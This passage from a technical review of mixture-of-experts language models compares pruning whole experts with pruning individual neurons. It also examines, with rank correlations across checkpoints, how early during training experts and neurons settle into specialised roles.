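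In the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B, removing the least-used half of the experts cut the average coding score from 63.6 to 1.0 percent, while removing half with REAP left it at 61.9 percent. The model's ability to write code therefore depends on which half of the experts remains, and some rarely used experts are essential to it.

### Removing neurons across experts

Zhou and colleagues removed neurons instead, using their RAMP score, which measures the size of a neuron's contribution to a layer's output. They ranked the neurons of all selectable experts in a layer together and deleted the lowest-ranked ones, so one expert can lose nearly all its neurons while another loses almost none. They computed the scores on eleven groups of text, the nine from their earlier analysis and two of multiple-choice questions, on finance and law.

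The method has two versions. The summed version adds up a neuron's scores over the groups. The balanced version divides each score by the layer's total for that group and uses the neuron's highest share. Suppose a layer's scores total 1,000 for mathematics and 100 for medicine. A neuron that scores 5 on mathematics alone has a sum of 5 and a share of 0.5 percent. One that scores 2 on medicine alone has a sum of 2 and a share of 2 percent. The summed version ranks the mathematics neuron higher, while the balanced version ranks the medical one higher.

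With 75 percent of the neurons left, the summed version kept 91 to 98 percent of the original performance in all six models. For Qwen3, the balanced version scored 84 percent on HumanEval and 81 percent on MBPP, whereas removing a random quarter of the neurons had cut both scores to almost nothing. With 50 percent left, the summed version kept 61 to 88 percent of the original performance, depending on the model.

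Zhou and colleagues compared their neuron pruning method with released REAP versions of GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3. The table shows the better version of neuron pruning for each model, which is the balanced one for GLM-4.7-Flash and the summed one for Qwen3. It splits the eleven tasks into six in which the model only rates given answers and five in which it writes its own.

| Model | Rating answers | Writing answers | All eleven tasks |
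|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, original | 70.1 | 80.2 | 74.70 |
| 75% of neurons kept | 66.6 | 78.3 | 71.90 |
| 75% of experts kept (REAP) | 60.5 | 79.2 | 68.99 |
| Qwen3, original | 77.3 | 79.8 | 78.45 |
| 50% of neurons kept | 69.7 | 32.2 | 52.66 |
| 50% of experts kept (REAP) | 51.3 | 72.2 | 60.77 |

In both GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3, neuron pruning leaves the model better at rating answers than REAP does, but worse at writing them. These differences vary in size between the two models, so neuron pruning does better overall on GLM-4.7-Flash and REAP does better overall on Qwen3.

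### Rating answers and writing them

Generating text is a harder test for a pruned model than choosing between given answers. To choose correctly, the model only has to give the correct option a higher probability than the others, so it can be much less certain than it was before pruning and still be right. When it generates text, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one mistake can spoil the rest. If a pruned model made a fatal error on one token in a thousand, only about 14 percent of its 2,000-token answers would be free of such errors. This may explain why Qwen3 with half of its neurons scored 68 percent on C-Eval, a multiple-choice test, but below 1 percent on HumanEval, which requires writing code.

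It can't explain why REAP has the opposite pattern, with good writing but large losses on rating answers. The texts used for scoring probably matter more. According to Zhou and colleagues, REAP uses general text and code. Six of their eleven text groups are multiple-choice questions, and two are in Chinese. On GLM-4.7-Flash, two exams in Chinese account for about two thirds of neuron pruning's lead over REAP. That lead may be due more to the choice of texts than to any advantage of pruning neurons over pruning experts.

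Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of the texts directly by scoring Qwen3's neurons again with only the five groups of free-form text, still keeping half of the neurons. HumanEval rose from 0.6 to 63.4 percent and MBPP from 4.0 to 66.8 percent, but the model kept 80 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tasks instead of 91 percent. Half of the neurons were therefore enough to solve many programming problems, but the first selection had removed too many of the neurons needed to solve them.

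How a method combines domains also matters. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the summed version averaged 67.86, below REAP. The two versions differ by 4.04 points, more than neuron pruning's lead of 2.91 points.

The two methods also leave the model with different amounts of computation. After REAP, Qwen3 still runs eight complete experts on every token. Zhou and colleagues estimate that removing half of the neurons leaves it running only about two thirds as many neurons per token as before. This difference could account for some of REAP's advantage on Qwen3, and the comparison does not separate it from the effect of removing whole experts rather than individual neurons.

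The surviving neurons are unevenly distributed across experts. When half of the neurons are kept, the half of the experts with the most surviving neurons contain 76 to 89 percent of them in the summed version and 68 to 83 percent in the balanced one. Removing whole experts can therefore approximate neuron pruning, but it would also remove many important neurons in the other experts. RAMP gives higher scores to neurons in experts that run often, so this unevenness is not evidence that neurons are grouped by function.

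### Survival and redundancy

In the comparison between REAP and neuron pruning, the aim of both methods is to prune a model while keeping it good at everything. The results can show how much of a model is dispensable, but not whether mathematics and medicine rely on different experts. EMO's subsets and the REAP models made for code come closer to testing this, because their developers chose which experts to keep for one subject or task.

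Even then, an ability that survives may not have been concentrated in the experts that remain. The deleted experts might have supported it just as well, much as other experts in Switch could replace the functional experts after a little fine-tuning. To rule this out, a researcher would have to run the deleted experts alone and compare both halves with random sets of the same size. If the ability survives in both halves, the neurons behind it are redundant. If it survives only in the chosen half, that half contains something the ability depends on, though the neurons responsible could still be spread over dozens of experts.

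## When in training the grouping appears

Nearly all the experiments so far examined finished models, but two studies compared checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues studied checkpoints of T5 and Switch and concluded that experts take on their roles first and individual neurons settle into theirs later. In 2026 Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison in newer models.

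### Rank correlation between checkpoints

Both studies rank neurons by a score at one checkpoint, rank them again at the next, and compare the two orders:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of neurons and d is how many places a neuron has moved. The result is 1 if the order stays the same, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if the order reverses. Take four neurons:

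| Neuron | Score at first checkpoint | Score at second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Every neuron moves by one place, so the rank correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. If neurons 1 and 2 form one expert and neurons 3 and 4 another, the experts' averages are 0.85 and 0.65 at both checkpoints, and their correlation is 1. If the experts are instead {1, 3} and {2, 4}, the averages go from 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.8, and the correlation is −1. The grouping alone can therefore make experts look very stable or very unstable, even when the neurons are the same.

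### Experts and neurons in T5 and Switch

Zhang and colleagues trained base-sized versions of T5 and Switch from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved them every 5,000 steps. They scored each neuron by its predictivity, which is how well its activation alone separates the positive and negative examples of a narrow test. They scored each expert by the average predictivity of its neurons. They then calculated the rank correlation of these scores between neighbouring checkpoints for every test and layer and averaged the results.

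Expert rankings reached a correlation of 0.9 after about 15 percent of training, or 30,000 steps. Neuron rankings took about 75 percent, or 150,000 steps, to stabilise.

Functional experts, which hold more specialised neurons than expected by chance, also appeared early. Their share of all experts rose quickly in both models and then stayed fairly level. In Switch it fluctuated strongly around 20,000 steps and took longer to settle than in T5. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because experts the router doesn't select get no learning signal. They suggest starting with a dense model and gradually making it sparse.

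T5 has no built-in experts, so Zhang and colleagues used MoEfication to divide the neurons of the last checkpoint into groups, then applied the same groups to all the earlier checkpoints. This makes the early appearance of functional experts more convincing in one respect, because groups chosen to fit the final weights should fit the early weights less well. But the result doesn't show that T5 already had the same groups early in training. Dividing the checkpoint at 30,000 steps might group the neurons quite differently, and Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

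Experts can also change their roles long after they first appear. In Switch's lowest expert layer, tests about similar words tended to share their best experts from early in training onward. Three higher layers also showed this tendency at first, but it peaked early and then disappeared.

### Are averages simply steadier?

An expert's score is an average over many neurons, so it might seem bound to be steadier than the score of a single neuron. But averaging also makes experts more alike, which makes it easier for their order to change. If a and b are the neurons' scores at two checkpoints, and each group has n randomly chosen neurons, the ordinary correlation between group averages is about

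(Cov(a, b) / n) / √(Var(a)/n × Var(b)/n) = Cov(a, b) / √(Var(a) × Var(b))

The n cancels, leaving the correlation between individual neurons. Averages over random groups are therefore no steadier than single neurons, at least by this measure. An expert's average can be steadier only if its neurons share something that changes more slowly than their individual scores.

Zhang and colleagues checked this with 1,000 random partitions. The real experts settled notably faster than the random groups, so averaging alone can't explain their result.

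However, expert rankings can be very stable even if the neurons in each expert share very little and most of what they do is still changing. Suppose that 10 percent of the variation in neurons' scores comes from a stable component common to each expert, and the other 90 percent changes completely between checkpoints. The correlation between checkpoints would be 0.1 for single neurons, but 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/192) = 0.96 for the average scores of experts with 192 neurons.

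### Neurons and experts in OLMoE and OpenMoE

Zhou and colleagues compared 34 pre-training checkpoints of OLMoE and seven of OpenMoE. They scored neurons with RAMP, which measures how much a neuron contributes to its layer's output, and added up the scores within each expert. They then correlated these totals between neighbouring checkpoints, separately for eleven kinds of text and for every expert layer. The table gives the median correlations, including those from post-training, for which they used OLMoE and another open model, Instella.

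| Model and stage | Neurons | Experts | Comparisons in which experts were steadier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, pre-training | 0.939 | 0.990 | 99% |
| OpenMoE, pre-training | 0.842 | 0.916 | 76% |
| OLMoE, post-training | 0.997 | 0.998 | 69% |
| Instella, post-training | 0.997 | 0.999 | 86% |

Experts were steadier than neurons in both models during pre-training, though in OpenMoE the neurons were steadier in about a quarter of comparisons. OpenMoE's first checkpoint comes after 200 billion of its 1.1 trillion tokens, or 18 percent of training. In the 2023 study, expert rankings had already stabilised by that point, so OpenMoE's checkpoints start too late to show whether its experts settled equally early.

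Zhou and colleagues did not report a random-partition control for these correlations. The calculation above suggests that averaging alone should not produce the gap. However, it applies to ordinary correlations, and rankings of very uneven scores may behave differently. A few neurons with very large scores could also dominate an expert's total.

Even with random partitions, it would be hard to tell what the neurons in an expert share, because RAMP scores rise with usage. Experts that consistently run more often will keep high totals even if their neurons have no function in common. A better test would combine random partitions with the version of RAMP that corrects for usage.

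Expert rankings are much less stable over longer periods. Between OLMoE's first and last pre-training checkpoints, the correlation was 0.34 for neurons and 0.43 for experts. If the changes in each of the 33 intervals were independent, multiplying the median correlations would give a correlation of about 0.13 for neurons and 0.71 for experts. This rough calculation suggests that many changes in single neurons later reverse, while changes in experts tend to add up. In OpenMoE, the correlation between the first and last checkpoints was 0.45 for neurons and 0.53 for experts. Experts may therefore still be changing roles even when their rankings are highly stable between neighbouring checkpoints.

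### Changes inside experts

To find out whether neurons change only because the router does, Zhou and colleagues looked for intervals in which at most 5 percent of the routing load moved between experts but the neuron correlation was below 0.90. They found 240 cases in OLMoE and 27 in OpenMoE, each for one kind of text in one layer. On separate texts, 209 and 22 still met both conditions. These are about 4 percent of all comparisons in OLMoE and 10 percent in OpenMoE. The share in OLMoE is low partly because neuron correlations below 0.90 are uncommon in that model.

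In all 267 cases, importance moved more between neurons within the same expert than between experts. Among the largest 1 percent of changes in each model, 89 percent in OLMoE and 76 percent in OpenMoE went in the same direction on the separate texts, so noise from the choice of texts does not fully explain them. Neurons can therefore gain or lose importance while their expert's share of the work stays almost the same. Each expert may still have received different tokens, because two experts could exchange many tokens without changing how many each receives.

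Zhou and colleagues also repeated their domain analysis at every checkpoint. After just 20 billion of OLMoE's 5 trillion training tokens, the sets of important neurons overlapped by 71 percent for two samples of the same kind of text and by 21 percent for different kinds. The difference stayed between 48 and 52 percentage points for the rest of training. The enriched experts, which hold an unusually large share of the neurons exclusive to one kind of text, held 67 to 73 percent of those neurons throughout. OLMoE's neurons were grouped by domain almost from the start, even though many of the neurons involved later changed.

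In OpenMoE, the grouping kept growing. The enriched experts' share rose from 49 percent at 200 billion tokens to 63 percent at the end.

Neither model has a checkpoint from before training. Even a router with random weights can send different vocabulary to different experts, and RAMP would count this as enrichment. Testing an untrained OLMoE would show how much of the early grouping came from training.

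### Early settling of routing

The early grouping in OLMoE fits what Muennighoff and colleagues found when they compared the model's routing at several checkpoints with its final routing. After 20 billion tokens, up to about 60 percent of the eight experts selected for a token were the same as at the end of training, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. At 40 percent of training, up to about 80 percent were the same. Later layers settled earlier, and the first layer was much slower than the rest. The top-ranked expert also took longer to settle than the full set of eight.

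Other models show a similar pattern. In the largest model of *FLAME-MoE* (2025), routing quickly came to resemble its final form in the first few thousand steps, and by the middle of training most layers matched the final routing on over 70 percent of choices. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) reports up to about 60 percent agreement with the final routing after 5 percent of training in smaller models. In the small models of Falke and colleagues, specialisation by language and the evenness of expert use stabilised after 25 to 30 percent of training. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that routing settles early, and slightly more firmly when training repeats the same data.

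*FLAME-MoE* also reports that experts gradually specialise in particular tokens. However, it follows only the two tokens in which each expert was most specialised at the end of training. Tokens chosen this way will tend to show an upward trend even if specialisation is not increasing overall.

*OpenMoE* makes the stronger claim that routing was fixed from about the warm-up phase at the start of training, and stayed fixed even when the developers cut code from 52 to 20 percent of the training data and changed the training objective. The published plots cover only two tokens, "ed" and "an". Wang and colleagues think that OpenMoE's routing depends so much on single tokens because the model was not trained enough.

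Zhou and colleagues' results are also evidence against a fully fixed router. The number of tokens each expert processed had a rank correlation of only 0.19 between OpenMoE's checkpoints at 200 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens. Load balancing may explain part of this, since experts with nearly equal loads can easily change order, but such a low correlation is still hard to reconcile with routing that hardly changed. Two common word fragments also may not represent the rest of the vocabulary.

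### Post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, followed by training on preferences between answers. Most of the change occurred during supervised fine-tuning. The median neuron correlation between the base model and the fine-tuned model was 0.972 in OLMoE and 0.853 in Instella, while the correlations for experts were 0.989 and 0.915. In later steps, both kinds of correlation were above 0.997.

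Although the medians for post-training as a whole are high, fine-tuning made a sizeable change to Instella's neuron rankings, on average larger than in either of the two training stages before it. But the grouping by domain barely changed, and the share of exclusive neurons in enriched experts rose only from 75.5 to 78.0 percent. Muennighoff and colleagues likewise found that OLMoE used its experts in much the same way after post-training as before.

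### Groups first, neurons later?

For pre-partitioned models, the evidence supports a limited version of the coarse-to-fine hypothesis. Routing takes much of its final form early, and expert rankings are more stable than neuron rankings in Switch, OLMoE and OpenMoE. However, only the Switch experiment includes a comparison with random groups, and only OLMoE shows grouping by domain near the beginning of training. Expert rankings in OLMoE and OpenMoE also changed a great deal over the whole of pre-training, so the early structure is more a rough division of work than a fixed set of roles.

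The hypothesis is less well established for dense models. The T5 result includes the random-partition control, but it comes from one small model, and Zhang and colleagues found its groups only at the end of training. Zhou and colleagues studied no dense models.

Other evidence raises doubts about the second half of the hypothesis, that neurons in dense models eventually settle. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared OLMoE with the dense model OLMo-7B on 906 simple facts and associations, such as countries and their capitals. They scored each neuron by how much its output raised the probability of the right answer, and selected the top 1 percent at each checkpoint. They measured the overlap between neighbouring checkpoints by dividing the number of neurons in both top sets by the number in at least one.

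In OLMoE, this overlap rose to 27 percent early on, fell to 17 percent and then climbed to 44 percent by the end. In OLMo-7B, it peaked at 10 percent and fell to 5 percent by the last checkpoint, so the dense model's most important neurons were still changing almost completely between checkpoints. The importance of its whole layers was also unstable, which is another sign that combining many neurons doesn't guarantee stability.

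The two models differ in training data, size and length of training, so the contrast may not be due to the experts. Wang, Li and colleagues also did not group the neurons, so OLMo-7B may have had stable groups even while its top neurons changed. A test would be to run MoEfication separately on early and late checkpoints of a dense model and compare the groups. If the same neurons were grouped together in both much more often than in random partitions, the groups would have formed early. If not, T5's early functional experts may only reflect a loose similarity between neurons that formed clear groups much later.
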